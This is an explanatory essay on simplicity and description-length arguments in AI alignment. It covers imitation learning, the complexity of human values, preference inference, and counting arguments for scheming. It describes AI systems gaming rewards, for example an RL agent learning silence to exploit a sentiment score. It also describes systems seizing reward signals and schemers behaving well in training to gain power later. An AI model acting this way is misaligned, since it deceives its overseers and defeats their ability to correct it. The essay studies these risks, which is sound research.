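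If Δ is 60, the imitator on its own would almost never make the switch. An agent that pursues reward can seek out the switch, and 60 bits spread over a million actions is only 0.00006 bits per action. The result matters when the reward differs from what the developers want and near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward signal.

More human data helps very slowly. As the data grows, more simple events have already happened, so the agent has to wait for a more complex one. But there are always simple events that haven't happened yet, such as reaching step 10^12. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

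They also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an open language model, played a student in a conversation and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The agent's reward was a score for how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a fixed KL budget, relative to Mixtral's own predictions, for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The budget was 10 nats (about 14 bits) in some runs and 20 nats (about 29 bits) in others.

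With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of the nats at the start, because once the silence was established, Mixtral predicted more of it. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it moved towards silence but couldn't always stay silent. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's transcripts above the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons.

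A budget of 10 nats lets an agent adopt behaviour that the imitator would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that humans wouldn't show, but it doesn't test whether high-reward policies are simple in general. Language models also tend to continue repeated patterns, which may explain why silence used so little of the budget, regardless of program length.

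The danger here comes from adding a reward-seeking agent to the imitator. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that advanced systems trained only to imitate humans would probably not cause extinction. It rejects both Christiano's malign-prior argument and the argument about deceptive optimisers in *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

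A predictor could avoid the error in the ten-bit example by detecting that its two remaining programs disagree. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) does this. It ranks its models of the human by current weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, the human acts instead.

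Suppose one model gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.3. In the ten-bit example, the true program has about 0.1 per cent of the weight. If α is 0.0005, the imitator keeps the true program and asks for help because the two predictions contradict each other. If α is 0.01, it drops the true program and makes the error.

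So α has to be small enough to keep the truth in the set. If the true model starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w. But a small α also makes the guarantee about requests for help much weaker. With A possible actions, the expected sum of the cubes of the request probabilities is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

Even if w is as large as 1/1,024, the bound for two actions is about 2 × 10^17 when α is one sixteenth of w. A sum of cubes can also stay finite even if the requests never stop, though they must become rarer.

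The number of requests for help can be much lower than the bound. In a toy example, an imitator with about half a million candidate models recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, or on about 4 per cent of the steps where a client wanted a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs. But the true model was one of the candidates, as the theorem requires, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this assumption is often unrealistic for a real person.

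The same cautious imitator would repair the KL penalty. As long as the true model stays in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would, so an agent within 20 bits of the imitator is also within 20 bits of the human. But the agent must sometimes stop and ask, and Cohen and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to approximate the method efficiently.

Christiano thought there was a significant chance that malign models outweigh the true one by 2^100 or more. An efficient learner probably runs one hypothesis most of the time, so running enough others to include the true one could multiply the computation it needs by a similar factor.

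*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) avoids this search by comparing a few complete models. The method takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and computes the probability that each of the k models assigns to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it rejects the output, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer.

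The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Suppose two of three models each produce an unsafe output once in a billion attempts, while the third produces it 30 per cent of the time. With s = 2 and R = 100, the chance of that output is at most one in ten million.

The method's drawback is that it often gives no answer when the models have little in common. The chance of no answer is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities. With R = 100, this chance is about 0.6 per cent if Z is 0.05, but 90 per cent if Z is 0.001. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

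The guarantee also fails if too few of the models are safe. Models trained on similar data with similar methods may have the same inductive bias. If that bias favours a rule that goes wrong at some later step, all the models may learn that rule and give the same wrong answer.

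## What it means to say that human values are complex

Description length also appears in arguments about an AI system's goals, as distinct from its predictions. The best-known premise in these arguments is that human values take many bits to write down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this premise as part of the case that alignment is hard. How strongly it supports that case depends on what the bits describe and what the AI already knows.

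### Yudkowsky's claim

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a page on a site that Yudkowsky used to explain alignment concepts, makes the claim about an AI that must do the right thing "without further looking at humans" once its programmers finish it. According to the page, the AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of information in Kolmogorov's sense, and a short program that directly states a goal would not lead to acceptable results.

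The claim doesn't cover what Yudkowsky calls "meta" solutions, such as an AI that studies people and asks them about unclear cases. Such an AI might have a fairly short program. The claim also excludes programs that nobody could or should run. A Turing machine with 100 states might pick out human values by re-running evolution until a species like ours appears. On length alone, that machine would refute the claim, but Arbital rules it out because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. So the relevant measure is closer to a description length with a speed penalty than to K itself.

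One reason to think human values are complex is that people value many things for their own sake. The philosopher William Frankena's list of such things includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Freedom belongs on the list even if it also makes people happy, because a powerful AI that cared only about happiness would have no use for freedom. It would have better ways to produce happiness, such as creating vast numbers of brains set to maximum pleasure.

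Arbital's other reason for calling human values complex is that very few long strings can be compressed much. This tells us what to expect of a string drawn at random, but human values did not arise that way. Almost all possible tables of numbers are incompressible too, yet a few laws of motion compress centuries of planetary positions. Past attempts to reduce all value to one principle, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt with pleasure, have failed. This is better evidence that values are complex, although it covers only the principles people have tried.

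### Fragile values and misunderstood values

The claim that value is fragile is separate from the claim that it is complex. In Arbital's example, an AI has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, and it may achieve none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. The missing bytes might be the ones that require somebody to be conscious of the happiness. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend.

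How complex something is doesn't determine how fragile it is. A ten-digit phone number takes only about 33 bits to specify, but a caller who gets one digit wrong reaches a stranger. A photograph of a face may take a million bits, but it still shows the same face with 5 per cent of its pixels wrong. The fact that human values have a long description therefore doesn't imply that a small error in it would be disastrous.

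The usual examples of fragility remove a whole component of human values, such as consciousness or novelty. Katja Grace has pointed out that these are very specific ways of being slightly wrong. An AI's concept of a good outcome might differ from ours in less damaging ways. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares such AIs to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes on doctored pictures that would fool no human. It suggests that AIs with somewhat alien motivations might be similar, but calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this with systems smarter than we are.

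The complexity claim also doesn't imply that an AI would fail to understand human values. A tax code has a long description, but accountants still learn it. Yudkowsky says he hasn't thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would approve of.

### Three description lengths

"Human values are complex" can refer to three different quantities. Let V be a function that rates outcomes as people would want them rated. One of the quantities is K(V), the length of the shortest program that specifies V from scratch, and this is the one Yudkowsky's claim is about. Suppose, for illustration, that K(V) is 10 million bits.

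If the program can read D, a large collection of records of what people do and say, it no longer has to contain the facts about people, but it still needs a method for turning those records into ratings. If the method takes 50,000 bits, then K(V|D) is 50,000. Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* is about finding such a method, such as one that learns from labelled examples. According to another Arbital page, the method is plausibly much shorter than V, but as of 2017 every formal proposal for one had quickly failed.

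Finally, suppose the program can read W, a world model that already represents V as one of about a million concepts. Picking out V takes about 20 bits. If telling the system to rate outcomes by that concept takes another 100 bits, then K(V|W) is about 120 bits.

| What the program can read | Description length of V in this example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000,000 bits |
| Records of human behaviour and speech | 50,000 bits |
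| A world model that already represents V | 120 bits |

These numbers are consistent with one another. A program can always describe V by first describing W and then pointing into it, so, apart from a small constant,

K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V|W)

If K(V) is 10 million bits and the pointer takes 120, the world model W must take at least about 9,999,880 bits. W still contains the information about human values, which came from the process that built it.

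A short pointer to V is little evidence that the AI will end up with the right goal. In this example, W may also contain the concepts "what the people rating the AI will reward" and "what people say they want in public", identified by numbers of the same length. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, all three goals would be equally likely. A better world model may shorten the pointer to V, but it also shortens the pointers to the alternatives, and only the differences in length affect the odds. The argument that simplicity favours scheming also relies on such a difference.

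Learning from data has a related difficulty. If the labelled examples leave 50 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition undetermined, 2^400 definitions fit them equally well. Finding the right one would take 400 yes-or-no questions, even if each answer eliminated half the remaining candidates. K(V|D) could still be small, because it measures the length of the shortest program that extracts V from the data, whether or not anyone can recognise that program.

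### The genome as an upper bound

Evolution shaped the innate part of human values and passed it on through DNA, so the size of the genome sets a rough limit on how much information that part can contain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so takes 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. This limit doesn't count the information in the machinery that turns a genome into a person.

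The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, which sets an upper bound on the information needed to specify innate values. This rules out the idea that they need something like a record of every atom in the brain. But the bound is 750,000 times the 1,000 bytes in Arbital's example, and the true figure could be far lower because much of the genome has nothing to do with what people want.

A genome is a program written for cells, so running it in Python would require a translator that simulates the development of a human body. Even if the translator's code were short, running it might take as much computing power as the programs that Arbital excludes. The genome also doesn't contain what people learn from their parents, language and culture. And even after simulating an adult human from the genome, someone would still need a rule for extracting that person's values from the simulation.

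A trained language model gives another upper bound. If a model rates outcomes about as well as a typical person, its weights, plus a short program to run them and pose the question, specify roughly human judgement. One participant in the debate over GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, estimated that it was about a thousand times the size of the genome. He was therefore not surprised that it could represent human values, but said he would be surprised if models much smaller than the genome could do so accurately. This can be tested, since a model with 1.5 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 6 billion bits, about the size of the genome.

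### Barnett's argument from language models

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) claims that models like GPT-4 weaken the older case for expecting alignment to be hard. Barnett separates three problems. The first is getting an AI to understand human values, which he agrees MIRI's researchers never thought would be the obstacle. The second is value identification, which means producing an explicit function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. The third is getting an AI to care about human values.

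An AI might understand human values without solving value identification, because it might lie about them or stay silent. Barnett argues that GPT-4 gives sensible answers to ethical questions, which anyone can read. It also generally does what users mean instead of what they literally say. He concludes that such models are on the way to identifying values about as well as an ordinary human does.

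Barnett thinks MIRI's researchers had also expected this part to be difficult. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called it a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett doesn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at tasks like this. He thinks the complexity of value shows that programmers can't write human values by hand and that an AI must learn them. Since training already works by learning, he considers this little evidence of how hard alignment is.

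Barnett argues that, in the toy example, nobody has to write the 10-million-bit function any more. A program needs only a short instruction to send a description of an outcome to a language model and read the rating. This gives developers an interface they can use in training, which a concept somewhere in a network's weights does not provide by itself.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that Barnett had missed a step. He wrote that the claim that wishes have hidden complexity was about getting something complex into the AI's preferences. Getting it into the AI's predictions is a different task, which he considered straightforward for a superintelligence. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them but has a bigger problem.

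In later comments, Yudkowsky acknowledged that a perfect function for rating outcomes might simplify some approaches to alignment. But it would not reduce the complexity of what has to go into the AI, and the function also has to exist physically. If the function is a person pressing a button, an AI that seeks high ratings may drug the person or build a robot to press it. Barnett replied that he expects developers to keep control of supervision, because judging an output is usually easier than producing it and because they can use other AI tools to help.

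Another critic of Barnett's argument observed that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Defenders of Barnett's view answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge. That answers the practical objection, but both instructions are short, so length can't be what makes one of them useful.

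If Yudkowsky's point concerns preferences, we still need to know what complexity adds to it. One commenter reconstructed the argument as follows. Some process determines what an AGI, an AI with general human-level abilities, ends up valuing. We don't know how to steer this process towards a specific goal, and left alone it probably penalises goals that require long descriptions. Human values require a long description, so the AI is unlikely to end up with them.

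Another commenter objected that the conclusion follows even if human values have a short description. If nobody can steer the process, the chance that it produces a particular 100-bit goal chosen in advance is about 2^−100, or one in 10^30, which is already negligible. Complexity makes a practical difference only when developers have partial control. Suppose they can fix 50 bits of the goal and coin flips determine the rest. The chance of getting a 60-bit goal is then about one in a thousand, while the chance of getting a 10,000-bit goal is 2^−9,950.

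So the argument works only if there is a limit on how much information developers can put into an AI's goals. There is evidently no such limit for its behaviour, since training already produces networks that compute extremely complicated functions. Yudkowsky's allies respond that the world corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad preferences. An AI that reasons badly will probably make worse predictions about astrophysics, but one that doesn't care about human welfare may predict just as well. This is a reason to expect an AI to learn what humans value more easily than it comes to care about it. But it doesn't establish how many bits of information developers can put into an AI's goals, and training on human ratings does penalise bad preferences that show up in the AI's behaviour during training.

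### Complexity in the AI's own language

In a similar exchange about the choice of language, Soares agreed that Arbital's phrase "algorithmic complexity" was misleading in this context. He wrote that what matters is whether value is simple in a language made up of the AI's own concepts, which depend on everything the AI has observed. If value were complex on an ordinary reference machine and simple in that language, he would say that value was complex but that its complexity had turned out to be no great obstacle. He didn't particularly expect this.

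Soares also conceded that one possible support for the older argument fails for language models. A mathematically simple AI with little exposure to people might find humanity completely foreign, but a model trained on human text does not start out that way. He still worried that there will be many concepts close to the right one, and that an AI pursuing one of those instead would produce a much worse result. The argument therefore depends on the fragility of human values rather than their complexity.

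Soares saw little evidence that language models' concepts are either compact or correct. He compared the models to monkeys, which evolution selected for passing on their genes but which have no concept of genetic fitness. His correspondent replied that monkeys lack the concept because they can't reason abstractly about genes, whereas a model that understands human text must grasp the concepts that the words express. It is hard to see how a model could discuss a concept well in thousands of contexts without representing something close to it. But Soares was asking how the concept behaves in situations that no text describes, and good conversation is much weaker evidence about that.

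A third analogy from these discussions is about the process that selects the goal. Alice wants to grow meat from cow cells and estimates that this requires changes at about 500 places in the genome. Bob says a new formula can score any genome for this purpose, so a short program can specify the target. Alice answers that this doesn't help because she can't edit the cells. Although a short Python program can describe the target, a process that mutates cells would still have to make about 500 changes to reach it. An opponent replied that the analogy fits only if developers can't use a model's knowledge to direct its behaviour, and that there are several plausible ways to do this.

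### What each side predicts

Both sides expect AI systems to answer moral questions accurately, so accurate answers don't settle the dispute. Barnett predicted in 2023 that AI systems would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do, and he was willing to bet on it. Yudkowsky's view implies that a sufficiently capable system will do at least that well.

They disagree about what happens when a capable system optimises hard for such judgements, or gets options it never had in training. On Barnett's view, the ratings should stay accurate in either case, and a system trained on them should keep doing what people mean. Yudkowsky expects a system that seeks high ratings to get them in ways nobody wanted, or to turn out to have been pursuing something else. Soares's view gives a reason to look for cases where a model's concept of a good outcome matches ours on familiar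 examples but differs on strange ones.

A year later, Barnett wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as users intend, and that fears of AIs rigidly following badly specified goals had been misguided for these models. This behavior is evidence against the broom story, but weaker evidence against the worry about preferences, because a system with other goals could also follow instructions well as long as doing so served those goals.

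### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal values

Suppose we try to infer V from what people do instead of writing it ourselves. People make systematic mistakes, so we have to work out at the same time what they want and what mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that Occam's razor doesn't separate the two.

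They describe a person by a planner and a reward function. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if

p(R) = π

To give the inference every advantage, they assume that the observer already knows π completely. Watching the person for longer would therefore add nothing.

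Someone in a canteen takes cake when it is at eye level and salad otherwise. The natural interpretation is that they want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. At least three other interpretations fit exactly the same behaviour.

- *A fixed policy with zero reward.* The person wants nothing. The planner ignores the reward function and always outputs "cake if it is at eye level, otherwise salad".
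- *A greedy planner.* The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else, so every choice is perfectly rational.
- *An anti-greedy planner.* The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else, so every choice is the worst possible one.

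Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. All three are about as short as the policy itself. Suppose the shortest program for π takes 10,000 bits. The extra parts needed to turn π into any of the three pairs are a constant zero, a search for the largest or smallest number, and a check on whether an action matches π. If these add at most 50 bits, each pair takes at most 10,050. No compatible pair can be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward function gives π. If that step takes 10 bits, every compatible pair needs at least 9,990. The degenerate pairs are therefore within 60 bits of the shortest compatible pair.

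The same method reverses any interpretation. We can change the sign of every reward in the natural pair and replace the planner with one that does for each reward function what the old planner did for its negative. The new pair produces the same behaviour, but it now describes a person who wants to be unhealthy and mostly fails. The two sign changes add only a few bits to the description, and in some languages they add none. Engineers often write problems in terms of a quantity to minimise, and in a language designed for such problems, the planner that minimises is the shorter one.

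An AI that picks the wrong pair could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that if any reward function might be the true one, every course of action risks at least half of the worst possible loss. A speed penalty doesn't help, because the pair with zero reward runs as fast as the policy. Requiring a short planner or a short reward function doesn't help either, because each of the three pairs has one or the other. Requiring the two to have similar lengths would exclude all three pairs, but not a combination that uses the zero-reward pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

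### Is the natural interpretation longer?

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs have close to the minimum description length, but not that the natural pair is longer than they are. This matters more than Armstrong and Mindermann allow. They treat small differences in length as negligible, but under the universal prior a difference of 60 bits means odds of about 10^18 to 1 in favor of the shorter pair.

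One critic argues that the natural pair could have this advantage. If people have a reward function and a planner, the shortest program for their behaviour may work by running the planner on the reward function. Every degenerate pair contains π, so it would contain that program plus some extra code. In the example, the natural pair would take 9,990 bits and the degenerate ones 10,050. The same critic argues that if Occam's razor can't separate a theory from its mirror image here, it should fail in physics too, where it plainly works.

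Armstrong and Mindermann instead conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the natural pair is much longer than π. Any pair that matches human judgements about rationality has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which choice is rational in famous decision puzzles. An interpretation of someone's behaviour therefore contains information about the interpreter as well as the person being interpreted.

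The conjecture seems likelier than the critic's alternative, because there is no reason evolution would have built people from a separate planner and reward function. The shortest program for human behaviour may describe brains in quite different terms. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* argues that we describe people's preferences in order to satisfy them, which is a different purpose from predicting what they will do. The comparison with physics fails for a similar reason. Physical theories that agree on every observation are equally good for prediction, but an AI trying to satisfy someone's preferences could do opposite things under two interpretations that agree on every action the person takes.

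### Would modest assumptions be enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann think learning values may still be possible. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, combined with data, would be enough.

This hope is compatible with the conjecture, because an assumption can be short enough for a programmer to write down easily but still too long for the universal prior to favor the natural pair. Suppose the assumption that picks out the natural pair once π is known takes 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of text. The natural pair then takes about 12,000 bits, only 2,000 more than π, but under the universal prior it still loses to the degenerate pairs by about 1,950 bits. The theorem therefore rules out leaving the choice to simplicity,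 but leaves open the possibility that someone who knows what to ask for could specify the natural pair with a brief instruction.

The difficulty is finding the right instruction. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If our canteen visitor finds cake at eye level on most days and takes it 80 per cent of the time overall, this model implies that they value cake more than salad by ln 4, or about 1.4 units. More observations only increase confidence in this estimate. Because the model allows for random errors but not for temptation, it treats a systematic weakness as a preference.

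Assuming that people are fully rational doesn't exclude every bad pair either, since the greedy pair describes a fully rational person. We would also have to assume that rewards depend on outcomes such as health, not on whether an action is the one the person was going to take anyway.

Looking inside the person's head might provide more information. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want to win money and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she may want her opponent Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be judging his hand by his confident manner. She takes the same action under two exactly opposite rewards. We could tell which reward she has from her algorithm if we knew that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that. Steven Byrnes suggested in an exchange with Armstrong that even a perfect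 model of a brain might not help without a function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

Language models seem to offer a short way to specify such a function, because human text is full of judgements about what people want and where they go wrong. A model that has learned these judgements has learned many of our normative assumptions, and an instruction to use them can be short. But writing is also behaviour, and treating "I wish I ate less cake" as better evidence of what someone wants than the fact that they ate the cake is itself a normative assumption, though a modest one that most people would accept. The instruction also has to specify whose judgements to use and how to ask for them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently when the questions come in a different order.

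## Counting arguments for scheming

Just as many reward functions can explain the same human behaviour, many goals could lead an AI to behave well in training. A model that shares its developers' goals has a reason to do what they reward. So does a model whose goal is to fill the world with postage stamps, if it expects good behaviour now to give it more power to make stamps later. According to the counting argument, training will probably produce a model that schemes in this way, because many more goals would lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour.

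### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith considers models that pursue goals and understand that they are in training. Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in each episode, or round of training. Four kinds of model would score well:

- A *training saint* wants gold coins in the episode for their own sake.
- A *misgeneralised* model wants something else that nearly always goes along with collecting coins.
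- A *reward-seeker* wants the episode's reward itself.
- A *schemer* wants something beyond the episode, and collects coins in order to gain power later.

All the models except the schemer need a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, as long as scheming is a good way to achieve it. That is a substantial condition. For example, scheming may be pointless if good behaviour in training doesn't protect the model's goal from further changes.

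The strict counting argument is that more possible schemers than non-schemers score well, so, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith describes this argument but gives it little weight, because he can't see how to justify the inference. The inference would hold if gradient descent were equally likely to pick any high-scoring model, but the four kinds of model differ in ways that could affect which one it picks. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of each doesn't reliably predict where he ate.

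Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large count. If there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of candidates, a hundred extra steps are enough to find a non-schemer. A very large training run may take more than a million steps. But gradient descent needs some difference to act on, such as the extra computation a schemer spends on planning its deception. Steps that only increase reward can't separate two models that earn exactly the same reward.

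The hazy counting argument is the version Carlsmith finds persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a strong account of why training would avoid it. The number of goals still matters. Carlsmith wouldn't give significant weight to the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that requires one peculiar goal. He calls the argument "unprincipled and informal", and suspects he may find it convincing partly because people around him take scheming seriously.

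*Scheming AIs* puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent. The estimate is for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human level, understands its situation, and was trained with human feedback on varied, long real-world tasks.

### Christ, Luther and Pascal

Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) assumes that training is varied enough that a model must fully understand what its developers want. It counts three kinds of model, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God wants people to follow the Bible and three kinds of people do so perfectly.

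- *Christ* follows it because he already wants exactly what God wants. The corresponding model has the developers' goal built in.
- *Luther* follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and studies it to find out. The corresponding model has a pointer to what the developers want. A duckling has a pointer of this kind if it treats the first thing it sees as its mother, and the pointer fails if the first thing it sees is a human.
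- *Pascal* follows it because he is afraid of hell, though he would rather be doing mathematics. The corresponding model wants something unrelated and behaves well for strategic reasons, so it is a schemer.

Hubinger counts one Christ, since only one set of values exactly matches God's. He counts several Luthers, because different pointers can lead to equivalent Bibles, and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can have any long-term goal.

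Hubinger's talk then converts this count into bits, on the grounds that the more models there are of one kind, the fewer bits it takes to specify one of them. But Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity, because the bits add no evidence beyond the count. Hubinger then makes a separate argument, comparing the description lengths of the simplest goals of each kind.

### The same count predicts overfitting

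Belrose and Pope apply the counting argument to overfitting, where experiments contradict its conclusion. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits gives the right answers on its training examples but can do anything on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

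Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two four-digit numbers. Each number has 10,000 possible values, so there are 100 million input pairs, and there are 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one sum to every pair, which gives

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

possible functions. The training set contained 992 problems. Fixing those answers leaves about 10^430,096,561 functions that fit the training data perfectly. One chosen at random would get about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, out of nearly 100 million. The share of functions that get more than half right is so small that high-precision software rounds it to zero. Yet networks trained on this task do generalise to new sums.

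The count fails because it leaves out half of the calculation. For any two kinds of outcome, A and B,

odds of A over B = (number of A ÷ number of B) × (average probability of an A ÷ average probability of a B)

In the addition example, the first ratio favours overfitting by an enormous factor, but the second more than cancels it. The strict counting argument gives only the first ratio for schemers and non-schemers and assumes the second is about 1.

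Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so an inability to represent such functions can't explain why networks generalise. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks with an added incentive to give wrong answers on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on test data, where guessing scores 50. A normally trained network scored 98.5 per cent. The poisoned networks usually had weights close to those of the normal one, so gradient descent found a good solution even though many bad ones were nearby.

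The overfitting parody is strong evidence against counting functions and treating them as equally likely. It is weaker evidence about schemers, because good scores on ordinary tests show that training avoids overfitting, but a competent schemer would get good scores too.

### Indifference and goal realism

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. They argue that it works for dice because people build dice to land on each face equally often. But it wrongly predicts that dice will often balance on a corner if we apply it to the angles at which a die comes to rest, and it gives every event a probability of one half if we apply it to "either it happens or it doesn't".

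The philosopher Michael Huemer tries to save the principle of indifference by restricting it to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If X explains Y, we may spread our probability evenly over X, but not over Y. Belrose and Pope don't accept this view, but they think it may explain why people accept counting goals but not behaviours. On a view they call goal realism, a model has a "goal slot" whose contents explain what it does. We could then spread our probability evenly over the slot's possible contents but not over behaviours, and the parody would no longer apply.

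They defend the opposite view, goal reductionism, on which a model learns many habits that different situations trigger, and "goal" is a label people use to summarise them. They argue that specialised systems are more efficient, because a system that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one. They also doubt that an explicit internal objective would control behaviour in the way the argument needs. In their example, a hospital's AI uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Searching through more plans would lead it to ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than to blackmailing the hospital's administrators.

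Belrose and Pope take their other example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots. Where nearly all black dots are flies, a frog with either aim would snap at the same things and catch the same number of meals, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to Darwin's theory. Belrose and Pope conclude that the frog has no aim that precise, and that evolution and gradient descent only have to produce the right behaviour in situations the creature or model is likely to meet.

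John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that this answer is correct but very incomplete. The danger in scheming is that a model may behave differently in a situation that training didn't include, such as a real chance to seize power. Wentworth added that one can reduce goals to a system's internal mechanisms instead of its behaviour, and that evolution shaped whole organisms "end to end" and still made them highly modular. Goal reductionism therefore weakens the picture of a slot with random contents, but it doesn't exclude scheming, since job applicants and politicians misrepresent their motives whatever human goals consist of.

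Carlsmith raised a different difficulty in the discussion. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer, and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to give any particular resident a probability of about one in a thousand, even though nobody designed the town to make the residents equally likely culprits. Carlsmith asks why spreading probability evenly is sensible here but not for schemers. A partial answer is that residents are an obvious unit to count, and the murderer is certainly one of them. There is no agreed list of possible AI goals, so the probability of scheming depends on how one divides them up.

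### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied that the parody counts the wrong things, and illustrated the mistake with an exercise in which readers must find the error in a similar argument. In the exercise, some data points lie on a straight line, and a learner with a universal prior can either learn the line or memorise the points. The argument is that there is only one way to implement a line, whereas a memoriser can do anything everywhere else, so there are more ways to memorise and the learner will do that.

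Hubinger's solution is that a line can be implemented in more than one way. Adding comments or other bits that do nothing to the shortest program's output gives a different program for the same line. Suppose the shortest program for the line takes 100 bits, while storing the points takes 200 bits and setting the answers everywhere else takes another 50. Suppose also that every program has exactly 250 bits of memory and that all settings of those bits are equally likely.

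| | Line | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that must have particular values | 100 | 200 |
| Bits that set answers at new points | 0 | 50 |
| Bits that do nothing | 150 | 0 |
| Different functions | 1 | 2^50 |
| Different 250-bit programs | 2^150 | 2^50 |

Memorisation has 2^50 functions to the line's one, but the line has 2^100 times as many programs, because its 150 idle bits can take any values. More memory wouldn't change that ratio, since each extra bit doubles both totals. The 50 bits for new points don't make memorisation more likely overall, because they create 2^50 rules but make each one 2^50 times less likely. The ratio depends only on how many bits must have particular values, and the line needs 100 fewer of them.

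In the addition example, each answer takes about 14.3 bits, so a program that stores the 992 training sums needs about 14,000 bits. If a program that adds takes 1,000 bits, it has more than 2^13,000 times the weight of all the memorising programs combined, however many functions they compute. Counting by program therefore gives the correct prediction, that a learner with this prior will generalise.

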